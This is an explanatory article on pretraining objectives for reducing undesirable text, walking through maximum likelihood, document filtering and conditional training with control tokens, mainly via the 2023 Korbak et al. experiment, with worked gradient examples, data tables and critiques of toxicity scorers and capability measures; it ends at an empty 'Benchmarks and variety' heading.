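# Pretraining objectives for reducing undesirable text: filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood and reward weighting

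## Why pretrained models reproduce undesirable text, and how the objectives were compared

A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. It learns to do this mostly in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Web text contains insults, private addresses, false claims and badly written code, and a model that has learned to predict such text can also generate it. Developers usually address this afterwards through finetuning, a shorter phase of training on selected examples or human judgements. A smaller line of research changes pretraining itself, by altering either the text or the objective, which is the quantity that training is designed to maximize. The central experiment in this research is in *Pretraining Language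 Models with Human Preferences* (2023), where Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models under the standard objective and five alternatives. The alternatives remove undesirable text, label it, penalize it or (in two variants) give it less weight.

### The standard objective

The standard objective is maximum likelihood estimation (MLE): training adjusts the model's parameters so that the text it was given becomes as probable as possible. Writing π for the model, θ for its parameters and x for a document, Korbak and colleagues state it as

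$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \sum_{j=1}^{|x^i|} \log \pi_\theta\left(x^i_j \mid x^{\leq i}_{<j}\right)$$

Here x^i is the i-th segment of the document (a sentence, or a line of code), and x^i_j is the j-th token in that segment. The expression after the bar stands for all the tokens before that one. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the preceding ones, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The division into segments has no effect under MLE, since the double sum runs through all the tokens in order. It matters for the alternatives, most of which treat some segments differently from others.

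The formula gives every token the same weight regardless of the text's content, so a token in a slur counts as much as one in a recipe.

For example, suppose the text so far reads "Goodbye, my dear" and only three tokens can follow. The model gives "friend" a probability of 0.6, "fool" 0.3 and "idiot" 0.1. The training text continues with "idiot", and a toxicity classifier has flagged the sentence.

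The model computes a raw number z, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so the observed token y has log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z). Differentiating with respect to a token's logit gives 1 from the first term if the token is y and 0 otherwise, and −p from the second term, where p is that token's probability. The gradient is therefore 1 − p for the observed token and −p for every other token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same result with the sign reversed, because it minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a likelihood.

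| Token | Probability | In the text? | MLE gradient on the logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| friend | 0.6 | no | −0.6 |
| fool | 0.3 | no | −0.3 |
| idiot | 0.1 | yes | +0.9 |

Changing the logits by exactly these amounts would make the probabilities about 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31, which triples the probability of "idiot". The classifier's flag has no effect because MLE does not use it.

Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the observed token's probability lowers those of the two other tokens, even though nothing in the text marks them as wrong. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes this effect as implicit suppression through the softmax. The other tokens fall in proportion to the probability they already had, so the harmless "friend" loses most. The gradient on the observed token is also larger when the model gave that token a lower probability. If the text had continued with "friend",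 the gradient would have been (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1), less than half as large on the observed token.

In a real model the gradient passes through the logits into parameters that all contexts share, and each step is far smaller, so a single insult barely changes the model. The effect comes from repetition. If the same opening occurs many times in the training text and a given token follows it in a share q of the cases, the average gradient on that token's logit is q − p, which is zero when the model's probability p equals the frequency q in the data. Suppose the corpus continues "Goodbye, my dear" with "idiot" one time in ten. The model in the example already gives "idiot" that probability, so it is at its optimum and will keep giving "idiot" one chance in ten. A larger model, or one trained for longer, gets closer to this point, but MLE does not push it further toward polite text.

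The frequency of a piece of text also depends on what came before it. An insult is more likely after a paragraph of insults than after a paragraph on gardening, and a good predictor reflects this. Korbak and colleagues point out the same pattern in code: a model given a low-quality program tends to continue it with more low-quality code, even if the user wanted something better.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, measured something close to this in much larger models. They took 546 known defects from open-source Java projects, gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and had them write the next line. GPT-4 produced the correct line in 12.27% of these cases, against 29.85% on ordinary code. On average, 44.44% of the faulty lines the models wrote were identical to the historical bug, and for GPT-4o the share was 82.61%. The researchers conclude that old bugs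 in the training data have biased the models. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot fully separate it from the simpler possibility that some mistakes are natural at that point, both for programmers and for models trained on their code. Either way, the models reproduced the human error, and training a model only to predict human code does not discourage this.

In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) argues that the pretraining objective is misaligned with what designers want as long as nobody can guarantee that every training document shows behaviour they would want from the model. He lists offensive language, privacy violations, falsehoods and social bias as the main results. The 2023 experiment covers the first two and adds code style, but leaves out falsehood and bias, which are much harder to rate automatically, sentence by sentence,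 over billions of tokens.

### How much of the training text is undesirable

Estimates of how much undesirable text a pretraining corpus contains depend heavily on who counts it and how. Korbak and colleagues drew their natural-language text from the Pile, a public corpus of 825 GiB of text from 22 sources (*Datasheet for the Pile*, 2022). In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran a toxicity classifier over every sentence in the Pile and found at least one flagged sentence in 8.27% of the documents. They also estimated that it contains about 19.9 million email addresses and 38 million phone numbers. Both estimates are corrected counts. Only 43 in 100 of the email matches they checked by hand were real addresses, so they scaled the raw email count down accordingly.

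In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) reported lower figures, classifying 2.1 to 4.1% of the pages they sampled from three large web collections (Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb) as toxic. They judged whole pages by intent and put neutral treatments of a harmful topic, such as a news report on a violent event, into a separate class, which made up another 3.4 to 10.6%. Elazar and colleagues would probably count a single rude sentence in a long forum thread, but Mendu and colleagues might not.

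The percentage of documents that are undesirable also tends to understate how much of the text they make up. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that highly toxic documents in the Pile are about 3.5 times as long as the average document, and 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely to contain various kinds of personal data. Toxicity and personal data therefore tend to occur together, in long documents that also contain much other text.

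### The design of the comparison

The alternatives to MLE need a way to tell good text from bad. In the experiment, a scorer, which is either a classifier or a set of rules, rates each segment. The reward, R, is the negative of the scorer's output, so a clean sentence has a reward near zero and a worse one has a more negative reward. Korbak and colleagues set up three tasks, each with its own scorer, and trained a separate model for every combination of task and objective.

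| Task | Training text | Segment | Scorer | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | sentence | Detoxify, a neural classifier | probability that the text is toxic |
| Personal data | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | sentence | Scrubadub, pattern rules plus a name recognizer | detected items per character |
| Python style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | line | pycodestyle, a rule checker | breaches of the style guide PEP8 per character |

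Each scorer defines undesirable text differently, and none of the definitions quite matches the everyday one. Detoxify was trained on online comments, with toxicity defined as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive people out of a discussion. Scrubadub detects personal information such as email addresses, credit card numbers and social security numbers, but it also flags the names of people, places and organizations, so a sentence about the mayor of Paris can count as a leak. Pycodestyle checks layout, such as the spacing around operators, so the code task tests for bad style and not for whether the program works.

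Some objectives can use the reward as a number, while others have to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. For the second group, the experimenters set a threshold, t, and text whose reward falls below t counts as unacceptable. The thresholds are strict for the objectives that sort single segments. For toxicity, they correspond to a Detoxify probability of 0.00056 or 0.00078, depending on the objective, so even a sentence with a one in a thousand chance of being toxic counts as unacceptable. For personal data and Python style, the threshold is zero, so one detected item is enough. The flagged text therefore includes a great deal that few readers would object to.

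The flag also applies to the whole segment. In the example above, "Goodbye", "my" and "dear" are flagged along with "idiot", so an objective that acts on flagged segments acts on all four words.

All the models have the architecture of gpt2-small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Each was trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, the amount that made the best use of computation for a model of that size according to scaling laws of the time. Korbak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for every task and objective. For objectives with their own settings, such as the threshold, they picked the configuration that did best on two measures, the undesirability of the model's samples and the model's distance from GPT-3. The main results use the same two measures, which gives the alternatives a slight advantage over MLE, which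 has no such settings to tune.

### What they measured

The main measure is the misalignment score, where lower is better. Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 unprompted samples of 10 to 128 tokens from each model, scored them with the task's scorer and took the average. The MLE model scored 0.0141 on toxicity.

The 1.4% figure is an average probability of toxicity, not the share of samples that are toxic. It would be the same if 58 of the 4,096 samples were certainly toxic and the rest certainly not, or if every sample had a 1.4% chance of being toxic. The experimenters therefore also tracked the worst samples separately. Even the untreated model rarely produces anything offensive without adversarial prompts, so any improvement can lower the average by at most 1.4 percentage points. A harder test used prompts chosen by an adversary.

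The sampling method lowers the misalignment score further. The experimenters used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and nucleus sampling at 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. In the example, the temperature raises "friend" to 0.69 and lowers "fool" to 0.26 and "idiot" to 0.05. The first two now total more than 90%, so nucleus sampling removes "idiot" and the model cannot produce it. These settings are common for generating readable text, but they exclude some text the model has learned to produce, so a low score is weaker evidence about the model's full distribution than about its typical output.

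An objective could also reach a perfect score by ruining the model, since gibberish offends nobody. Capability therefore needs its own measures. The one that Korbak and colleagues rely on most is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT3}}, \pi_\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{p_{\text{GPT3}}(x_n)}{\pi_\theta(x_n)}$$

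They generated 4,096 texts of up to 64 tokens with GPT-3, this time without sharpening the probabilities, and computed how much less probable each text was under the small model than under GPT-3. A small divergence means that the small model assigns these texts probabilities close to GPT-3's. For Python, they used Codex, a 12-billion-parameter relative of GPT-3 for code. They say the measure is sensitive to the worst failures, such as endless repetition.

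Three benchmarks supplement it:

- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and tests the language models without any further training.
- GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, of which they used eight. Each model first receives further training on the task, so GLUE tests what the model has learned to represent and not what it tends to write.
- HumanEval, for the Python models, asks for short programs and runs them against test cases. A problem counts as solved if one of 10 (or one of 100) attempts passes.

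The MLE models averaged 72.1 on GLUE in both the toxicity and the personal-data task. OpenAI's gpt2-small scored 76.0, and a model with no pretraining scored 53.4. MLE pretraining therefore added about 19 points, so a loss of one point is small, but a loss of ten would undo about half of the gain.

### Limits that bear on every result

The same scorer, Detoxify, both guides the training and grades the output. If it misses a kind of insult, the training doesn't reduce that insult and the evaluation doesn't count it, so the model looks less toxic than it is. The experiment can't show how much toxic text Detoxify misses. For a rough idea, Mendu and colleagues tested another widely used toxicity scorer, Google's Perspective API, on 491 web pages that experts had labelled by hand. It found only 51% of the toxic pages, and one in five of the pages it flagged was not toxic. The pages were long and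 covered harms such as misinformation, which Perspective was not built to detect, so the result probably understates Detoxify's accuracy on plain insults. Korbak also stresses in his thesis that reward models have exploitable errors and that the people who supply the underlying judgements often disagree. In two well-known projects, pairs of annotators agreed in only 68% and 72% of cases.

All five alternatives to MLE learned from the same scorer, so its errors distort the ranking among them less than they distort the gap between any of them and MLE. The errors may still favour whichever objective follows the scorer most closely. An independent grader, human or automatic, would have shown whether they do, but the main measurements did not use one.

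The divergence from GPT-3 has a bias in the other direction, which Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3 is itself an MLE model trained on web text, so a model scores worse for differing from it in any way, including by using less bad language. Suppose GPT-3 gives the three tokens in the earlier example probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A model that matches it exactly has a divergence of zero. A model that cuts "idiot" from 0.1 to 0.001 and raises the other two in proportion has a divergence of 0.37 (in natural logarithms), although it has only become less likely to produce an insult. This effect accounts for some of the apparent loss of capability under every alternative objective. Korbak and colleagues report very similar results when the reference model is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 finetuned on human feedback, which suggests that the bias is modest. Still, where the divergence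 and the benchmarks differ on how much capability an objective loses, the benchmarks are the better guide.

The models are also small. They have less than a thousandth of the parameters of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. They were trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about 1% of the Pile, while the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists newer public corpora of 1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens. Models this small cannot hold a conversation or follow instructions, so the experiment measures what they write unprompted or when continuing a fragment. Scale could change the results in either direction. A larger model matches the frequencies in its training text more closely, including those of undesirable text. It is also better at telling contexts apart, so it may produce insults only in contexts where they fit, and a test without prompts would seldom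 find them.

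## Filtering: removing undesirable documents before training

The simplest alternative to MLE changes the text and leaves the rest of training alone. A scorer rates every document in the corpus, the developer throws out those that score too badly, and the model trains on the remainder in the standard way. Korbak and colleagues write the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Filt}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

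Dividing the sum of the segments' rewards by the number of segments, |x|, gives the document's average reward. A document whose average is above the threshold t counts in full, as under MLE. A document below it contributes zero to the objective and produces no gradient, so in practice the developer deletes it before training to save computation. Every objective had the same token budget, so the filtered model was trained on the retained documents several times.

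In the earlier example, if the filter has removed the document, the gradients on all three tokens are zero and "idiot" keeps its probability of 0.1. Filtering lowers that probability only indirectly, through the documents that remain. Each time the same opening continues with "friend", training raises the probability of "friend" and, through the softmax, slightly lowers that of "idiot". The model ends up matching the frequencies in the filtered data. Suppose "idiot" follows the opening in 100 of its 1,000 occurrences in the corpus. If the filter leaves 300 occurrences, 3 of them with the insult, the model settles at 1% instead of 10%. If the filter had removed insults and harmless text at the same rate, the model would have stayed at 10%, however much text the filter removed.

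### What a document-level threshold removes

The toxicity filter's threshold is so low that one sentence can cause an otherwise clean document to be removed. The filter discards any document whose sentences average more than 0.00078 on Detoxify's scale from 0 to 1. The average document in the training set has about 1,700 tokens, or roughly 70 sentences. If 69 of them score 0.0006, a single sentence with a 2% chance of being toxic raises the average to 0.00088, and the filter discards the document. If one sentence were certainly toxic, the document would need about 5,600 of these clean sentences, the length of a novel, to stay under the threshold.

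For personal data and Python style, averaging does dilute individual violations. The personal-data filter allows 0.000286 detected items per character. A 100-character sentence containing one name scores 0.01, so the document is kept if it has at least 35 sentences and no other hits. Because the scorer calculates the rate for each sentence before averaging, a ten-character signature scores 0.1 and needs a document of 350 sentences. The Python filter allows one 40-character line with a single style violation about every 11 lines. The retained documents therefore contain some undesirable text, and the model learns it with full weight.

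Filtering can also make the opposite error and discard clean sentences because they are in a bad document. In the toxicity example above, it removes 69 unobjectionable sentences along with one doubtful one.

The paper describes t only as a percentile of the training documents' rewards. When Korbak and colleagues summarized the work on an online forum, a reader asked whether filtering had kept just 5% of the data, which would have meant 20 passes over it. The answer, given on the team's behalf, was that filtering kept the best-scoring 25%, which meant about four passes. The 5% figure comes from conditional training, which labelled only about the safest 5% of sentences "good". The reply does not specify which task either figure applies to.

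If the 25% figure holds for toxicity, the filter removed far more than toxic documents. Elazar and colleagues found a toxic sentence in 8.27% of Pile documents. Even if the filter caught all of these, they would make up only about a ninth of the 75% it discarded. Most of the discarded text was material an ordinary moderator would have kept. The experiment is therefore closer to training on the blandest quarter of the corpus than to removing insults from it, and its benefits and drawbacks are probably both larger than those of a milder filter.

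### Results on unprompted text and benchmarks

Filtering lowered the misalignment score more than any other method on Python style, and came second to conditional training on toxicity and personal data. It also does well when an adversary chooses the prompts. Korbak and colleagues report that filtering's misalignment scores kept falling throughout training with no clear plateau, although the last three quarters of training reused documents from the first quarter.

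| Task | Rank among the five alternatives on misalignment score | Capability penalty, by divergence from GPT-3 or Codex | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity | second | not the largest | GLUE 71.0 (MLE 72.1); LAMBADA below MLE |
| Personal data | second | largest of all methods | GLUE 71.4 (MLE 72.1); LAMBADA below MLE |
| Python style | first | largest of all methods | HumanEval equal to MLE at 100 attempts |

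In the Python row, filtering had the highest divergence from Codex of any method, yet it was the only alternative that closed the gap to MLE on HumanEval. The most likely explanation is a known bias in the divergence measure. Codex often writes lines that breach the style guide, so a model that has seen few such lines diverges from Codex even if it programs just as well. Another possibility is that programmers who write tidy code tend to write better code, in which case the filter also selected for competence, but the experiment cannot test this.

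The same reasoning applies only in part to personal data. Because Scrubadub also counts names, a threshold of roughly one match per 35 sentences must have excluded most news, history and biography. Text sampled from GPT-3 often contains such names, and a model trained on few of them will assign that text a low probability, so the divergence here probably reflects a real loss of ability. Anyone who wanted the model to write about the French Revolution would notice the loss, but it would have little effect on GLUE scores, which do not depend on the text the model generates.

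The GLUE losses are small, at 1.1 points for toxicity filtering and 0.7 for personal-data filtering. Under the toxicity filter, the largest drop on any task was in judging whether sentences are grammatical, from 33.8 to 29.9. Scores for recognizing the sentiment of film reviews fell by 1.8 points under the toxicity filter and 2.4 under the personal-data filter. Having less distinct text to learn from would explain both drops in sentiment scores. A lack of hostile language in training could explain only the first, because the personal-data filter was not designed to remove such language.

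The filtered model trained on cleaner text than the MLE model, but also on about a quarter as much distinct text, repeated four times. Korbak and colleagues did not train a model for four passes on a random quarter of the documents, which would have shown how much of the capability loss came from repetition alone. The repetition was also partly a result of the experimental design. The training set was about 1% of the Pile, so they could have replaced each discarded document with a clean one from the other 99%. Developers with spare text can do this, but those who already use nearly all the good text available could not replace what they lost to a filter that keeps only a quarter of the corpus. Korbak and colleagues argue that high-quality data are already the bottleneck for language models.

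### An uneven match with conditional training

Filtering removed whole documents, while conditional training labelled single sentences or lines. Korbak calls this "an unfortunate mismatch" in a footnote to his thesis, and explains that filtering smaller units would have required further changes so that the model could still generate full documents. A model trained on documents with sentences cut out will learn to write text that jumps from one point to another.

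The mismatch matters for the ranking because Korbak and colleagues found in the same experiment that conditional training worked substantially better with a label on every segment than with one label per document, the approach earlier researchers had used. They do not report a comparison between document-level labels and document-level filtering. The two methods also used different cutoffs, and a model that imitates the safest 5% of sentences should produce cleaner text than one that imitates the safest 25% of documents, whatever the training objective. Part of conditional training's lead on toxicity may therefore come from the finer unit and stricter cutoff rather than from the labels themselves.

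### Whose language the filter removes

The older objection to filtering is that toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to sentences that merely mention a minority or use a dialect the annotators did not know well. A filter then wrongly removes some of this text from the training data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) reported that reducing toxicity with such classifiers left models worse at predicting text about marginalized groups and text in their dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found a similar loss for detoxification methods more generally.

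Korbak and colleagues cite both papers as reasons to keep undesirable text in the training data, and add that filtering it all out "severely handicaps" a model's capabilities. However, their own filtered models lost about one point on GLUE, which does not seem severe. They did not measure the effect on minority language. Their version of Detoxify was trained on a dataset designed to expose this kind of bias, which should have helped, but their threshold works against it. With a limit of 0.00078, a very slightly higher toxicity score can be enough to exclude text in a dialect, even if the classifier does not mistake it for abuse.

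*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) includes the kind of control that the Korbak comparison lacked. The researchers trained small models on a corpus of 100 million words, including children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and transcripts of adults talking to children. Classifiers still flagged 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers trained one model with those sentences removed and another with an equal number of harmless sentences removed instead. Both models did slightly worse than the original on tests of grammar and basic world knowledge, and by about the same amount, so the decline came from having less text and not from losing toxic text in particular. Social bias, measured by how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, fell markedly only when the toxic sentences were removed.

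This reduction in bias does not necessarily contradict the 2021 papers, because the measurements differ. A model can favour stereotypes less often and still predict African American English poorly, and Trhlik and colleagues did not test for the latter. They removed about 3% of the text, sentence by sentence. This did not cause the difficulty Korbak describes because their model, which resembles BERT, fills in missing words and never has to write a whole document. For the same reason, the study does not measure how toxic the model's own writing would be. One of their other interventions gave stable results across four random seeds, but the exact size of the effect of removing toxicity is less certain.

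### Rewriting instead of deleting

If filtering hurts performance because it removes text, a developer could instead keep the text and change only the offensive parts. Trhlik and colleagues also tested this by having Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger language model, rewrite the toxic sentences while preserving their meaning. They discarded only the 0.42% that it could not clean up. Performance rose slightly, but bias fell only a little, far less than when they deleted the same sentences. They suggest that the rewriting model may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. Another possibility is that stereotypes survived because the rewrites preserved the sentences' meaning.

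In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues use a more elaborate method. They first train a small model on hate speech so that it predicts toxic wording well. A larger model then rewrites each text. At every step, the method compares the two models' probabilities and lowers the logits of the tokens that are most likely under the small model relative to the larger one. It produces several versions, scores each for low toxicity and for closeness in meaning to the original, and keeps the best.

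The researchers then finetuned existing models on the rewritten text and had each continue a set of prompts about minority groups 25 times. For GPT2-XL, a larger version of the model in the Korbak comparison, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.54 to 0.18. When the researchers only instructed the larger model to rewrite the text, without adjusting any logits, the chance fell only to 0.48. Trhlik and colleagues also relied on instructions alone and got a weak result, although they measured something different. Both studies suggest that just asking a model for a polite version leaves much of the problem in place.

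With the stronger rewriting, the variety of word pairs in GPT2-XL's output fell by about half, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their models' writing can become more cautious and formulaic. This may explain some of the fall in toxicity, because a model that repeats a few safe phrases will rarely produce toxic text. The same classifier, Detoxify, was also used both to choose the rewrites and to grade the final models. More importantly for pretraining, the researchers did not compare rewriting with deletion, and every model had already learned from ordinary web text before it was trained on any rewritten text. Their claim that the rewritten corpus is suitable for pretraining is therefore plausible but untested.

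Personal data is easier to edit out, since an address or a card number can usually be removed without changing what the page is about. The developer Reflection appears to work on this basis. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed sexually explicit and similar content from the training corpus of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. It treated sensitive personal data differently, scrubbing it from all the pretraining text. It plans to add filters for specific kinds of harm in future models. The filtering is narrow compared with that in the Korbak comparison, and Reflection relies mostly on later training to make Beam refuse harmful requests. The company does not report the effect of the filtering alone, and a developer is unlikely to train a second model of that size without filtering just to measure it. Whether a model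 that has seen less harmful text also becomes worse at recognizing it is a separate question, and the case for labelling text instead of removing it partly depends on the answer.

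## Conditional training: labelling text as good or bad

Conditional training keeps all the text and marks which parts are good. A scorer rates each segment, and a control token placed before the segment records the rating. Control tokens are special tokens added to the vocabulary. The model then trains on the labelled text with the standard objective. At generation, the developer supplies the "good" token, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed this token in training. Korbak and colleagues found this to be the best overall of the five alternatives they tested.

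### The procedure

Writing c^i for the control token in front of segment x^i, the objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta\left(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|}\right)$$

The token c^i is "good" if the segment's reward R(x^i) is at least t, and "bad" otherwise. The formula is MLE applied to the text with these labels added, which makes it roughly 4% longer at about 24 tokens per sentence. The model learns to predict the labels as well as the words, and the words in bad segments get full weight in the loss.

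In the earlier example, "Goodbye, my dear idiot" now follows a bad token. The gradients on the three logits are the same as under MLE, including +0.9 for "idiot", but the context now includes the bad token. Suppose "Goodbye, my dear" occurs 1,000 times in the corpus, 100 times with the insult, and a strict scorer labels only 50 of the 900 harmless sentences good. A model that matches these data gives "idiot" a probability of 0 after the good token and 10.5% (100 in 950) after the bad one. Early in training, the insult becomes more likely in both contexts because they share almost all their words and parameters. The two probabilities separate only as the model learns that the label predicts the wording.

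Korbak and colleagues used a toxicity threshold of 0.00056 for conditional training and labelled only about 5% of sentences good.

The experimenters left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled. This slightly reduced the divergence from GPT-3 and had a negligible effect on the misalignment score. They conjecture that GPT-3's text, which has no labels, is out of distribution for a model trained only on labelled sentences.

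They generated each sample by giving the model its usual start-of-document marker, followed by the good token. On the Python task, they set the probability of the bad token to zero at every step. The model could still write a good token before each new line, which they deleted afterwards. For toxicity and personal data, they blocked both control tokens so the output was ordinary prose.

At the end of the first sentence, the model assigns a probability of about 99% to a control token, matching how often one appeared there in training. Blocking both tokens forces it to continue as if the next sentence were one of the 1% without a label. The experimenters chose those sentences at random, so they contain good and bad text in the usual proportions. A perfect predictor would therefore apply the good label only to its first sentence, and later sentences would be cleaner than average only because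 they follow a clean opening. Samples ran to 128 tokens, or about five sentences, so this could have affected most of each sample. The low scores suggest that in practice the first label influenced the whole sample, or that a clean opening is usually enough to keep the rest clean.

The main extra computation is scoring the corpus, which filtering also requires. Detoxify is built on a network of 124 million parameters, the same size as the models in the experiment. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as scoring it, so scoring probably took around a third as much computation as training. For a large model the proportion would be tiny, because the scorer can stay the same size. A developer can also reuse the scores in later training runs.

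### Where the idea comes from

Researchers first used labels of this kind to give users more control. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text, with a control code at the start of every training sequence. Most codes named the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, a collection of books or a discussion forum. Given the prompt "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a giant spider under the code for horror stories and a positive review under the code for product reviews. An additional code could set the review's rating.

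Keskar and colleagues' source codes came from information that already accompanied the text, such as its web address, so nobody had to judge its quality. Any of the codes could be used at generation, since a user might want horror as much as reviews. Korbak and colleagues instead used a scorer to assign one of two labels, only one of which the developer intends to use at generation. They also labelled every sentence, whereas each source code covered a sequence of 256 or 512 tokens.

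Keskar and colleagues also used their model to find which code made a given text most probable, and hence which part of the training data the text most resembled. The same calculation is possible with quality labels. If a sentence is much more probable after the bad token than after the good one, the model in effect classifies it as bad. A conditional model therefore learns to tell good text from bad, whereas a model trained only on filtered text has seen few bad examples. Korbak and colleagues did not test how well their models could make this distinction.

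Another precedent is the decision transformer, a 2021 method for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act from recorded behaviour without trying anything out itself. It trains on sequences of rewards, states and actions. To use it, someone sets a high reward and the model predicts the matching action. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) say the method has drawn attention because it treats a control problem as sequence modelling. As in pretraining on web text, the data include a lot of poor behaviour that the model should learn from without copying.

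### The same target as a sentence-level filter

In his thesis, Korbak interprets conditional training through Bayes' rule. The distribution that the model approximates after the good token is

$$p(x \mid \text{good}) = \frac{p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)}{p(\text{good})}$$

where p(x) is the frequency of a segment in the training text. The scorer applies a fixed threshold, so p(good | x) is 1 for a segment that meets it and 0 for any other. The formula then divides the frequency of every acceptable segment by the same number, p(good), and sets the frequency of every other segment to zero. Deleting the unacceptable segments and training on the rest has exactly the same effect. For single segments, then, a perfect conditional model and a perfect model of filtered text would write the same sentences equally often.

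The scorer's mistakes also affect both methods equally. Suppose 2% of 100,000 sentences are toxic, and the scorer accepts 5% of the toxic sentences and 90% of the clean ones.

| | Good label | Bad label | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic sentences | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Clean sentences | 88,200 | 9,800 | 98,000 |
| Toxic share | 0.11% | 16.2% | 2% |

A filter with the same scorer, threshold and unit would keep the 88,300 sentences in the first column, of which 0.11% are toxic. The conditional model's target would have the same toxicity rate, so any advantage over filtering must come from what the model learns from the other 11,700 sentences.

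The potential advantage of conditional training over filtering grows as the threshold gets stricter. If only 5% of sentences are good, a sentence-level filter leaves about 166 million of the 3.32 billion tokens, and training would have to repeat them 20 times to process the same number of tokens. A conditional model trains on all the text once. It can learn grammar, facts and vocabulary from the 95% labelled bad, and needs the good sentences mainly to learn how they differ from the rest. Each sentence also stays in its original place, so the documents have no gaps.

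This reasoning explains how labels could beat a filter, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the two methods also differed in cutoff and unit of text. There is some evidence that the unit matters for filtering too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed a domain of knowledge from the training data and then trained the models to refuse questions about it. The refusal training worked better after filtering individual tokens than after filtering whole documents. This result bears only indirectly on the ranking, because refusing questions is a different skill from writing clean text unprompted.

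Statistical theory does not settle whether the bad examples should help a language model. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) studies how quickly one can estimate a distribution when each sample is labelled good or bad. If an estimator rules out every candidate distribution that is inconsistent with the labels, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, instead of the usual 1/√n. Objectives that treat the labels as one more smooth term in a likelihood keep the slower rate, and conditional training is closer to these. For some simple distributions, such as the Gaussian, labelled good samples are enough to achieve the fast rate. The paper's labels also depend on the unknown distribution (in the main example, a sample is good if it is sufficiently probable), whereas toxicity labels do not.

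Bayes' rule also implies that conditioning leaves the relative frequencies of acceptable sentences unchanged, which Korbak and colleagues count as an advantage for safety. If one acceptable sentence is twice as common as another on the web, it stays twice as common after the good token. Training gives no extra weight to sentences with even better scores. Korbak and colleagues relate this to quantilization, a proposal that a system should choose at random among the best few per cent of its options instead of always taking the best one. In the table, the scorer misses 100 toxic sentences, and a conditional model reproduces them at their natural rate. A model trained to maximize the score might learn to produce many more of whatever the scorer wrongly rates highly. Korbak and colleagues present the wider safety argument as a hypothesis, and their experiment does not include a model trained to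 maximize the score.

### Results on unprompted text

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity of the models' samples thirteenfold, from 0.0141 under MLE to 0.0011. On personal data it reached 0.0013 detected items per character, or about one in every 770 characters. It had the best misalignment score of all the methods on both of these tasks and came second to filtering on Python style. Korbak and colleagues also found roughly tenfold improvements in the worst samples, measured for example by the expected highest score in a batch of 25. The models were also more robust than MLE models to adversarial prompts.

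The toxicity result is still about twice 0.00056, the threshold for a good label. If the model perfectly copied the text labelled good, its sentences, scored one at a time, would average no more than that threshold. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the model's samples contained several sentences and Detoxify scored each sample as a whole. Still, one would expect such a gap if the good label lost some of its influence after the first sentence.

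The misalignment score fell throughout training with no clear sign of a plateau, and Korbak and colleagues suggest that more data would lower it further. Toxicity may not be able to fall much further, because only about one sentence in 20 on the web scores below 0.00056, and a model that imitates real sentences is unlikely to average much less. More data could still help with rare, severe failures, which an average this low hardly reflects.

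The experimenters compared the methods on safety and capability together using a trade-off frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method has both a lower misalignment score and a smaller divergence from GPT-3 (or from Codex, for Python). Conditional training was the only method on the frontier in all three tasks. For toxicity, it was the best on both measures. For Python style, it shared the frontier with filtering, although one caption in the paper contradicts the text by describing conditional training as strictly optimal there also.

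When measuring the divergence of conditional models from GPT-3, Korbak and colleagues put a good token before GPT-3's text, or before every line if the text was Python, and then computed its probability. This helped the conditional models somewhat, but it is a fair test of the model as a developer would use it. The measure therefore covers only how the model behaves after a good token, and Korbak and colleagues had not systematically compared its capabilities after good and bad tokens.

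### Benchmarks and variety

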